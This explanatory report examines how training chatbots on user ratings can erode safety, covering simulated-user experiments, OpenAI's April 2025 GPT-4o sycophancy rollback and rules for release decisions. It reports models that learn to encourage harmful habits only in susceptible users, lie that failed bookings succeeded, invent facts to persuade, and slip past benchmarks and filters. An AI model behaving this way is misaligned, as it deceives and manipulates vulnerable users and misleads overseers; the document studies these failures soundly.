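Meta trained the policy on the best of four responses. Suppose that a policy refuses such a request 95% of the time, and the heart model scores any compliant answer above any refusal. At least one of the four responses would comply in 19% of cases, and the policy would then be trained to imitate a compliant response. The KL penalty and the training on adversarial prompts would both limit this change, which may explain why the observed effect was so small.

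### Training on simulated ratings

An experiment on real users can't ethically reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. Williams and Carroll therefore simulated the users, with language models playing the people and giving the ratings. They presented the work at a machine-learning conference in 2025, and it covers four situations:

- A user tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, talks to a therapy chatbot and likes being encouraged.
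- A user asks for a booking, but the chatbot's booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as start smoking.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these situations. In each round, it held conversations, received simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and was trained to make the highest-rated responses more likely and the lowest-rated ones less likely. The next round used the updated policy.

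Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged the habits its users wanted to indulge and stopped mentioning the consequences. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk users out of travelling by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The other two chatbots learned to leave out the risks of a harmful choice and to agree with extreme political views. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

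In the first version of the therapy experiment, every user rewarded encouragement. Williams and Carroll then reduced the share of such users to 2%. Background notes in the prompt described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The policy learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sensible advice. The same thing happened when the notes did not call anyone gullible, so other cues were enough.

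Because the policy can tell users apart, it can earn high ratings from both groups by giving harmful encouragement only to the 2% who liked it. The preferences of the 98% who disliked it therefore do not protect the minority. If the policy had to treat everyone alike, the majority's low ratings would easily outweigh the minority's high ones.

Standard tests mostly missed the manipulative behaviour. On two measures of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. The test prompts did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

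Williams and Carroll tried two remedies. They first mixed public safety data into every round of training, where it made up as much as three-quarters of the data. This reduced harmful encouragement only slightly but improved scores on the standard tests, so the policy looked safer than it was. The problem was apparently the safety data's coverage rather than its amount, since those datasets contain few conversations like the ones in which ratings rewarded harm.

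Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking experiment it changed the kind of deception. The trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and more often steered users away from booking at all, which the filter did not flag as harmful. In the therapy experiment, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the trained model learned from the remaining borderline ones to give harmful encouragement.

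The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful responses, so the experiments don't measure how many real people would do so. Williams and Carroll themselves call the set-up with first-time harmful choices unrealistic. But the experiments do show how training affects a model once it has users who reward harmful responses, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users very likely has some.

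### What later experiments add

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the four situations with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. In the therapy setting, larger models tended to do less harm, with a correlation of −0.84 between model size and how much worse the models treated susceptible users. In the other two settings, the correlation was strongly positive, so larger models tended to do more harm.

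To find the reason, the researchers changed one feature at a time in the setting about first-time harmful choices. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and harm. The link reversed only when they also made all users write in the same style, so that a craving for validation no longer showed in their messages. Apparently, larger models respond better to an explicit reason for caution but are also better at noticing and exploiting a subtle cue. This is awkward for companies because ordinary users seldom say that they are vulnerable, though their writing may well suggest it.

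Existing safety training offered some protection, as two 7-billion-parameter models became much more harmful in the therapy setting without it than with it. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which compares five responses to the same prompt and so cannot reinforce a harmful response that the model never writes. By contrast, Williams and Carroll gathered 160 conversations per round and trained on the 10 best and 10 worst, so even a rare harmful response could become an example for the model to imitate if it was rated highly.

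The protection was hard to measure in advance. Three models from the same family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no sign of exploiting susceptible users before training, but the 4-billion model ended up worse than even the smaller models in the family. Most of seven existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful, and sycophancy scores predicted this strongly in only one setting.

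The same study also shows that training on satisfaction need not lead to harm. The simulated users gave lower ratings to plain refusals and cautious phrases, but in the two advice settings they rewarded responses that asked them questions. Many larger models in the therapy setting earned high ratings in such harmless ways. If the policy first finds a safe way to earn good ratings, the incentive to cause harm may have little effect.

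Training a model to please a simulated audience can also make its writing more appealing to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models learned to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. Human judges compared one model's sales pitches from before and after training, and chose the later version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Misleading or harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, though some of the increases were large only in relative terms. For the model the human judges assessed, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%.

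A harsher incentive produced a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials and rewarded them only for convincing a simulated juror. Against a stubborn juror, the models went from inventing about one fact per trial to inventing more than six. The best remedy combined instructions on acceptable tactics, a few good examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Changing a juror's mind differs from pleasing a user, but the experiment suggests that a penalty inside the reward can help when the model has also been shown another way to succeed.

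### Whether a moderate weight is safe

Meta's middle weighting is the best counterexample to the argument that training on ratings erodes safety. It increased heart reactions by 9.7%, with a small drop in helpfulness and a rise in safety violations that may be due to chance. Han and colleagues consider this a healthy balance, which is a reasonable judgement for a single update.

However, companies train more than once, and if each new candidate starts from the last one, the KL penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the original model. In the invented example with w at 0.3, the refusal rate falls from 95% to 92% in the first round, to 87% in the second, and to 61% by the fifth. With w at 0.1, the rate rises in every round. A company can interrupt the decline by going back to a general-purpose starting model, as Meta did, or by adding new safety training between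 rounds.

A weight that is safe for one kind of request may be unsafe for another. The example assumes that the safety model scores refusal 3 points higher than compliance, which might be true for a request for bomb-making instructions. For a subtler request, such as one for a plausible email asking pensioners for their bank details, it might score refusal only 2 points higher. With w at 0.1, the same training run would change the refusal rate from 95% to 97% on the first kind of request and from 95% to 87% on the second. If nine in ten test prompts were of the first kind, the overall refusal rate would rise to 96%.

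## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT because users in an A/B test liked it, although some of its expert testers had doubts. The company withdrew the model within days for sycophancy. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, and the New York Times later interviewed employees, some of whom described a more specific warning than OpenAI's accounts did.

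### The update and its withdrawal

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version. By OpenAI's description, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a fragile state.

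The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. It also added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. The company called this an early assessment and offered no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

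Several changes that each do little harm can do much more when combined. As an invented example, suppose that a candid answer gets 0.25 more reward than a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.1. If the starting policy gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, training with the old reward makes it candid 92% of the time. Any one of the changes lowers that to 82%, which a team might overlook or accept. With all three, the flattering answer gets more reward and the policy is candid only 38% of the time. A company therefore needs to test the combined model as well as each change.

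### The evidence before release

According to OpenAI, the people deciding on the release had the following evidence:

| Evidence | Result for the update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests, mostly for misuse by malicious people | No failure reported | Could block the release |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | No result reported | Mostly tracked progress |
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Counted in favour |
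| Hands-on testing by experts | Some found the model slightly off | Counted against, but lost |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Decided the matter |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | None |

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already said that the assistant should not flatter users or always agree with them, as Fortune pointed out during the rollback. However, OpenAI did not check for this behavior before a release.

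OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some of the experts were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The decision-makers gave more weight to the good metrics than to the experts' impression and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

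In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among staff who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure.

Most details about the release decision come from the reporters' unnamed sources. Engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety tests. The version that did best in the A/B test came to be known among staff as HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

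Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. One member said the team found HH off, and the article describes the model as too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in exaggerated language. The team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, according to three employees, but OpenAI still released HH.

This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but reported only a vague unease to the decision-makers. If the decision-makers heard the word "sycophancy", they had a warning specific enough to test before the release.

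The employees' account also casts doubt on part of the company's first explanation. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But HH apparently did better on daily return rate as well as on immediate preference, so a company that relied on return visits instead of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have chosen the same model. A test lasting months might have had a different result, but few companies would wait that long to release a routine update.

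OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG had drawn complaints too, as one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly called "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was therefore a poor standard for judging later candidates, since a model could be no more sycophantic than GG and still be too sycophantic.

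Return visits remained important after the rollback. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That target gives people who decide on releases a reason to favour whichever candidate brings more users back, though it does not prove that OpenAI weakened any safeguard.

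### Why the release went ahead

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that the company had hundreds of signals to check but none that showed what the testers had noticed, and that researchers instinctively trust a measurement over a hunch. OpenAI could have built a sycophancy evaluation, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI would have needed prompts in which users state false beliefs or describe bad plans, a grader for the responses, and a limit on how often the model could wrongly agree.

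However, a test alone would not have been enough. If OpenAI had only tracked the score, as it mostly did for deception and hallucination, the A/B result could have outweighed it as easily as it outweighed the testers' concerns.

Measuring sycophancy during the A/B test would have helped too, though an average could still miss the users most at risk. After a later model came out in August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, that would be about 70 people, and some of them might be pleased with responses that confirmed their delusions.

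The reward weighting is a second possible cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Lambert suspects that the company trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that the policy overoptimised for it. To prevent this, OpenAI could have lowered the weight on ratings or added a reward for disagreeing when the user is wrong. It could also have trained otherwise identical candidates with different weights, as Meta did with hearts, but it would still have needed a measure of sycophancy to know which weight was low enough.

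It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI's first account described thumbs ratings as one of its usual ways of teaching models to apply its principles, while its second called them an additional reward signal. Perhaps it had previously used them less directly. If so, how OpenAI used the ratings in training, or how much weight it gave them, may have mattered more than the fact that it used them.

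Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, offered a third diagnosis. He thought the biggest mistake was the decision to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the expert testers. OpenAI's process had no rule for what should happen when an expert raised doubts, so the decision-makers could discount them.

Giving every tester a veto would be excessive. Lambert points out that odd models are common in AI development and that their faults can be very hard to identify, so a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. A more practical rule would let a tester's concern delay the release until someone had turned it into a test. For example, staff could have written 100 prompts in which a user describes a foolish plan and given them to both GG and HH. If GG endorsed 20 of the plans and HH endorsed 45, the 25-point gap would be nearly four times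 its standard error of about 6.4 points. Writing the prompts and reading the 200 responses might take a couple of days, a short delay for an update to a product with 500 million weekly users.

The decision rule is the most useful of the three diagnoses for other companies. A sycophancy test or a lower weight on ratings would probably have prevented this particular failure, but the next one may involve a fault that nobody has thought to measure, as when Meta's chatbot learned to keep saying goodbye. Expert testers protect against such faults only if the company has to investigate what they report.

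### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI made a series of commitments in its two accounts. The evidence up to late 2026 is uneven:

| Commitment | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Done for GPT-5 in August 2025; less visible since |
| Let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a release, even without exact measurements | Unclear |
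| Add an opt-in "alpha" test for some updates | No clear public evidence |
| Give hands-on testing more weight in decisions | No clear public evidence |
| Improve offline tests and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec | Substantial progress on tests |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Done for at least some updates |
| Give long-term satisfaction heavy weight | Unclear; OpenAI tracks return visits but has not published the weighting |
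| Let users choose among several personalities | Done |

OpenAI made its clearest progress on sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o, describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward in training. On an offline test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, which it had not done in the April test. Sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in those to paying users.

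OpenAI does not specify whether the grader that supplied the training reward also scored these tests. If it did, the improvement would be less convincing. The results are also hard to follow over time because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has no separate section on sycophancy, although the company may still test for it.

Tests of how the chatbot treats vulnerable users took longer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. On these tests, the August version of GPT-5 stayed within policy in 51% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27% of the mental-health cases. An update on October 3 raised these figures to 98% and 93%. OpenAI chose difficult cases, but the August figures still show that, three months after promising better tests,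 it had released another default model without measuring two serious weaknesses.

The gains did not always last. According to the GPT-5.6 report, 98.5% of GPT-5.4's replies were within policy on a newer test that simulates long conversations about mental health, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5.5 and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published these figures after GPT-5.5 was in use, so they don't show whether the company knew about the drop when it released the model.

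The promise to block releases over behaviour is the hardest to check, because a company seldom announces a model that it decided not to release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it still relied on judgement even in established areas of safety. The main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI released it after noting that another of its existing models did about as badly on the hate speech, and after staff had judged the sexual content violations to be of low severity. It also released the August 2026 update despite the drop on self-harm.

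OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) links the blocking alignment evaluation to the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and act on its own. The evaluation is a real restriction, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would now stop a model for being too agreeable.

OpenAI has also begun to look for faults it did not anticipate, using the replayed conversations described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It searched GPT-5.6 Sol's responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. A similar search might have caught HH's flattery without a specific test for it, but only if the people or models reading the responses recognised flattery as a fault.

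Other commitments were easier to keep. Fortune (2026) reports that users can now choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. When OpenAI announced the August 2026 update, it also published the unfavourable self-harm result. In June 2026, according to Tech Times, 42 state attorneys general demanded records on sycophancy and user retention, so more evidence about OpenAI's internal decisions may come out.

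### Sycophancy and refusals

The episode shows that the model lost the safety behaviour of not endorsing delusions or dangerous plans, but it doesn't show that the model refused fewer harmful requests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects reports that ChatGPT praised a user for stopping their medication and allegedly supported plans for terrorism. However, people share the worst responses they see, and nobody knows how often the previous version would have responded the same way. HH had reached the A/B test partly because of its high safety scores, which suggests that it still refused most of the harmful requests in OpenAI's tests.

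The update did not cause everything that went wrong with ChatGPT that year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, three of whom died. Their reporting covers many months and several versions of the model, but HH was in service for less than a week.

The evidence that training on ratings can weaken refusals therefore has to come from experiments such as those by Meta and by Williams and Carroll. To find out whether such training also weakened refusals in April 2025, OpenAI would need to give GG and HH the same harmful requests and compare how often each refused.

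## Four ways to combine safety and satisfaction in a decision

When the A/B test results conflicted with the expert testers' judgment of the April 2025 update, OpenAI had no rule for deciding between them. A company could adopt one of four arrangements in advance. It can combine safety and satisfaction in a weighted score. It can set a floor, a minimum level of safety that a release must meet no matter how much it improves satisfaction. It can base the decision on long-term satisfaction, on the theory that users eventually abandon a chatbot that harms them. Or it can give a separate body the power to stop a release.

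Suppose a company has two candidates, B and C, to replace its current model. It measures satisfaction as the share of ratings in an A/B test that are thumbs-up, and safety as the share of harmful test requests that the model refuses. All three models mistakenly refuse harmless requests equally often, and they give an unsafe answer to every harmful request they don't refuse.

| Model | Change in satisfaction | Refusal rate | Unsafe answers per 10,000 harmful requests |
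|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | – | 97% | 300 |
| B | +2 points | 96.8% | 320 |
| C | +6 points | 93% | 700 |

### A weighted score

The simplest score adds the two changes, with a weight w on safety:

score = change in satisfaction + w × change in refusal rate.

With equal weights (w = 1), B scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 and C scores 6 − 4 = 2.0. The company therefore releases C, which gives more than twice as many unsafe answers as the incumbent.

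The best argument for a score is that almost every update makes something worse, and to write a formula the company has to state how much of one thing it will give up for another. It can then apply the same rate to every update, instead of putting safety first in one decision and satisfaction first in the next. A score also gives a candidate credit for being safer than required.

The main objection is that a large enough gain in satisfaction can offset any loss of safety. The weight is also hard to choose, because a small difference in it can change the decision. B overtakes C once w exceeds 4 ÷ 3.8, or about 1.05, so a company that valued a point of refusal 6% more than a point of satisfaction would release B instead of C.

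"Equal" weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on the units. If users rate 1% of responses, a 6-point gain in the thumbs-up share of ratings is only a 0.06-point gain in the thumbs-up share of responses. With satisfaction measured per response, equal weights give B a score of −0.18 and C a score of −3.94, so the incumbent stays, even though the models and the users' opinions haven't changed.

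Converting the weight into numbers of answers and users makes the judgement behind it easier to see. In a million conversations, of which 1% contain a harmful request, a one-point drop in the refusal rate means 100 more unsafe answers. A one-point rise in satisfaction means 10,000 more satisfied users, if the people who rate are typical and each has one conversation. With equal weights, 100 more satisfied users therefore offset one more unsafe answer. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained a harmful request, it would take 1,000 more satisfied users. An executive might approve of one of these trade-offs, or neither, but is unlikely to notice either in a formula with w = 1. The formula also counts a cruel joke the same as instructions for making a nerve agent, unless the company weights each answer by its severity.

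### A floor

With a floor, the company rejects every candidate below a minimum safety score, then releases the most popular of the rest. If the floor is 96%, one point below the incumbent's score, C fails and the company releases B. C would fail even if its satisfaction score were 60 points higher.

The case for a floor is that the people who enjoy C's better answers are mostly not the people its unsafe answers hurt. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster's email gets nothing from other users' satisfaction. A floor also protects against inflated ratings. If C's 6 points come from flattery, they raise its weighted score regardless of safety, but under a floor they count only once C has passed on safety.

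However, someone still has to decide where the floor goes, and in this example each possible outcome can come from either method:

| Setting | Model released |
|---|---|
| Weight on refusal below 1.05 | C |
| Weight between 1.05 and 10 | B |
| Weight above 10 | Incumbent |
| Floor 4 or more points below the incumbent | C |
| Floor at least 0.2 but less than 4 points below | B |
| Floor less than 0.2 points below | Incumbent |

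A floor one point below the incumbent lets a candidate lose up to a point of safety without penalty. Suppose candidate D gains 2.1 points of satisfaction and refuses 96% of harmful requests. D would beat B by a tenth of a point of satisfaction, although it gives 80 more unsafe answers per 10,000 harmful requests. A candidate E that gained 1.9 points and refused 99.5% would lose to B, because candidates get no credit for exceeding the floor. The company can correct both results by using a weighted score to rank the candidates that meet the floor. With w = 1, E would score 4.4, B 1.8 and D 1.1.

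A safety floor set relative to the deployed model changes with each update. If every update lowers the refusal rate by the one percentage point allowed, ten updates take it from 97% to 87% without any of them failing the safety check. A company can prevent this by adding a fixed minimum or by comparing every candidate with the same reference model.

An overall floor can miss a serious loss in a single category. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 harmful test requests concern self-harm, and all 20 of B's additional unsafe answers are to those requests. B's performance on self-harm has fallen by 10 percentage points, but its overall rate is still comfortably above the floor. The company therefore needs separate floors for the categories it cares about most. Adding floors makes it more likely that an acceptable candidate will fail one by chance, so the statistical tests have to allow for this.

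### The cost of refusing too much

If a candidate model falls below the minimum refusal rate for harmful requests, its team can usually get it to pass by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Suppose the current model refuses 97% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones, while a more cautious version refuses 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. In a million requests, 1% of them harmful, the cautious version gives 200 fewer unsafe answers but wrongly refuses 29,700 more harmless requests, or about 150 for each unsafe answer it prevents.

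Some of those mistaken refusals also do harm, such as refusing to tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A company that sets a minimum rate for correct refusals should therefore also set a maximum rate for over-refusal.

When a company sets several limits, it may find that no candidate meets them all. It then keeps the current model, which isn't always the safer choice. For example, a strict floor on self-harm would have stopped OpenAI's August 2026 update and left everyone who asked a factual question with the less accurate model. It would be reasonable to accept lower accuracy where the harm being prevented is severe, but the company should take the lower accuracy into account when it decides.

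### Strict and graded floors

A strict floor treats a candidate that misses by a tenth of a point the same as one that misses by thirty points. Companies that run many A/B tests often use a graded floor instead. *AgentX* (2026) describes a graded floor at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company where AI agents propose changes to the recommendation algorithm, code them and test them on users.

Each change must improve its main target by a minimum amount, and by more than chance would explain, without unacceptable damage to guardrail metrics. Severe damage to a guardrail metric blocks the change, and moderate damage sends it to human reviewers. A few metrics are only for monitoring. Different parts of the business have their own guardrails and thresholds. The Kuaishou team chose this design because automatic vetoes on every metric would reject good changes whenever a metric dipped by chance.

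A chatbot company might block any candidate whose refusal rate drops by more than 2 points, send candidates with a drop of 0.5 to 2 points to reviewers, and release and monitor any with a smaller drop. It would block C, release and monitor B, and send D, which drops by 1 point, to reviewers.

Kuaishou's guardrails protect business results, so its experience doesn't show whether such tiers prevent harm to people. Its exception route would be risky to copy. The route lets a change that does moderate damage go ahead if its benefit is large enough, which turns the middle tier back into a weighted score. A chatbot team with a very popular candidate would have a strong reason to ask for an exception. If a chatbot company wants the middle tier to work as a floor, its reviewers should consider only whether the loss of safety is real and how serious it is, without seeing the gain in satisfaction.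 For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, there is little reason to have a middle tier.

### Limits in training

Unlike a release rule, which chooses between finished models, training has to create one, and a pass-or-fail result gives little information about how to change the model. Developers therefore normally combine their reward models in a weighted sum. Constrained training is a compromise in which developers set a limit on harm and the algorithm finds the weight.

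Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this approach well known. It is now a standard baseline for newer methods, including the one that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes. Safe RLHF uses an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. A response counts as unsafe if its cost is above zero, and as safe otherwise. Training tries to raise the average reward, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost at or below zero.

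To do this, the algorithm trains the policy on

reward − λ × cost

and adjusts λ, the weight on cost, as it goes:

new λ = old λ + step size × average cost,

with λ never allowed below zero. While the average response is unsafe, λ grows and safety counts for more. Once the average is on the safe side, λ shrinks and helpfulness takes over.

In the invented example from the section on training with ratings, a weight of 0.3 on ratings lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 92%. A constrained algorithm with a minimum refusal rate of 95% would raise the weight on safety from 0.3 to about 0.33, where the pressures for and against refusing balance. The developers can choose the refusal rate they want without guessing which weight will produce it, but they still depend on the safety model to recognise the danger.

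Peng and colleagues point out that limiting only the average cost allows what they call safety compensation, in which very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Suppose the cost model scores a policy's responses to two prompts at −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe. Training may then improve only helpfulness and leave the unsafe response unfixed.

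Their fix, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with the larger of that cost and zero. The two costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the policy fails. A very safe response can no longer offset an unsafe one, and the average reaches zero only when every response is safe.

In each round of training, RePO sorts the policy's responses into safe and unsafe. It trains the policy only for helpfulness on the safe responses, and also penalises harmfulness on the unsafe ones. The penalty's weight grows, up to a cap, while any unsafe responses remain, and unlike λ in Safe RLHF, it never falls.

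Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two small models. They measured safety with the cost model and also had GPT-4 judge responses to a partly different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
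| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is the clearest case of compensation. Its average cost is well below the limit, yet the same cost model rates nearly a quarter of its responses unsafe. RePO did better on every measure in the table. In another experiment, the researchers started with a policy whose average cost was already acceptable, although almost half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost barely changed the number of unsafe responses, while RePO reduced it.

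RePO might also reduce over-refusal, because it doesn't reward making a safe response even more cautious. Whether it does is unclear, because the comparison has no separate count of mistaken refusals. RePO's average costs were lower than Safe RLHF's, so its responses were, if anything, more cautious overall.

The two safety columns show why a limit in training shouldn't be treated as proof of safety. The cost model used in training rated 96.1% of RePO's Alpaca responses safe, while GPT-4, which had no part in the training, rated 72.0% safe. Part of the gap comes from the different prompts or from a stricter judge, since GPT-4 also gave the untrained models much lower marks. But a company that relied only on the cost model would think its model far safer than GPT-4's ratings suggest.

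A company can therefore use a weighted reward in training and still apply a strict safety floor at release, as long as the release test has its own prompts and grader. The opposite combination, a strict limit in training and a weighted score at release, is weaker. Errors in the cost model would carry over into the policy, and a candidate with high enough user satisfaction could then pass the release test that might otherwise have caught them.

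### Long-term satisfaction

If unsafe answers eventually drive users away, a company might not need a separate measure of safety. It could see which model people still use after several months. This needs no weights or floors, and it makes the company's commercial interest the same as the user's, at least for harms that users notice. Kuaishou's system comes fairly close. Before deciding on a veto, it combines several business objectives into a lifetime-value score, so gains in some can outweigh a fall in another. OpenAI also counts return visits, but alongside its safety tests.

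The main objection is usually that some harm never reaches the person giving the rating. Unsafe answers would also be too rare to change the result, even if every one drove a user away. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 users, half of whom would normally stay. C gives 400 more unsafe answers than the incumbent. If each went to a different user and all 400 left, the company would lose about 200 users who would otherwise have stayed, which would lower retention by 0.2 percentage points.

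In Meta's data on new users, a thumbs-up share ten points higher went with 5% higher odds of staying. If that link were causal, C's 6 points of satisfaction would add about 0.7 points of retention and B's 2 points about 0.2. C would still win, roughly 0.5 to 0.2. Its lead would actually be larger, because users who get the help they wanted with a fraud have no reason to leave.

B could win if C's appeal wore off, as much of the appeal of a warm personality did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. But B would then win only because C had become less appealing, so an equally unsafe version of C that stayed appealing would beat B.

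If the company can wait for the data, long-term satisfaction is better than one day of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for ranking candidates that have already passed a safety floor, but it can't replace the floor.

Long-term profits may reflect harms that user satisfaction misses, but mainly because outsiders make the company pay for them. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Such penalties give companies a reason to avoid harm, but they come years after the release that caused it.

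### A separate body with power to stop a release

The arrangements so far decide releases by calculation. A separate body lets people stop a release whatever the calculation shows. It is most useful for catching a fault that nobody has measured, like the sycophancy that some of OpenAI's testers sensed in April 2025. It can also take the decision away from people with growth targets, such as OpenAI's late-2025 goal of increasing daily users by 5%.

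Given B and C, a competent body would ask what the extra unsafe answers were. If B's 20 were all about suicide, it might stop B even though B passed the floor. If C's 400 were mostly crude jokes, it might decide that the test was too strict. The main objection to the arrangement is this same freedom, because it still leaves the value judgement to a few people who may not apply it consistently or explain it. They depend on the company for their evidence, and possibly for their salaries. They may also become too cautious, since people will blame them for allowing a harmful release but seldom for blocking a useful one.

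Calls for separation have come mainly from outside the companies. In proposals that Georgetown Law (2025) published that November, three former federal consumer-protection officials urged AI companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". They also wanted companies to disclose who approved each release, tie pay and performance reviews to safety, and stop rewarding executives for sycophantic designs that keep users coming back. They doubted that companies would make these changes voluntarily, because the changes might conflict with how the companies make money.

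One of their questions for companies, how often a safety review overrode a commercial priority in the past year, would be especially revealing. An answer of zero could mean that the models are excellent or that the reviewers have no real power, and it would at least give someone a reason to find out which.

Five weeks later, state Attorneys General (2025) sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with 16 demands. The sixth repeats Georgetown's sentence about revenue and safety word for word, so the two documents should probably count as one proposal with growing support. The attorneys general also asked for:

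- safety tests for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, with the results made public
- named executives responsible for these problems and for product releases
- independent audits that regulators can review
- outside researchers who can test a system before its release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

The letter criticises training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in particular, and cites OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update.

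Neither document specifies what separation would involve. It could mean a minimum safety standard that can't be lowered to raise revenue, a safety team that reports to the board, or an outside body with a veto. Separating revenue from safety would also leave a gap, since a product team with no access to sales figures could still release C because users liked it. A modest version of separation would close that gap by having safety reviewers give their verdict before anyone sees the A/B results. OpenAI already runs its safety checks before the A/B test, so the order of work would hardly change.

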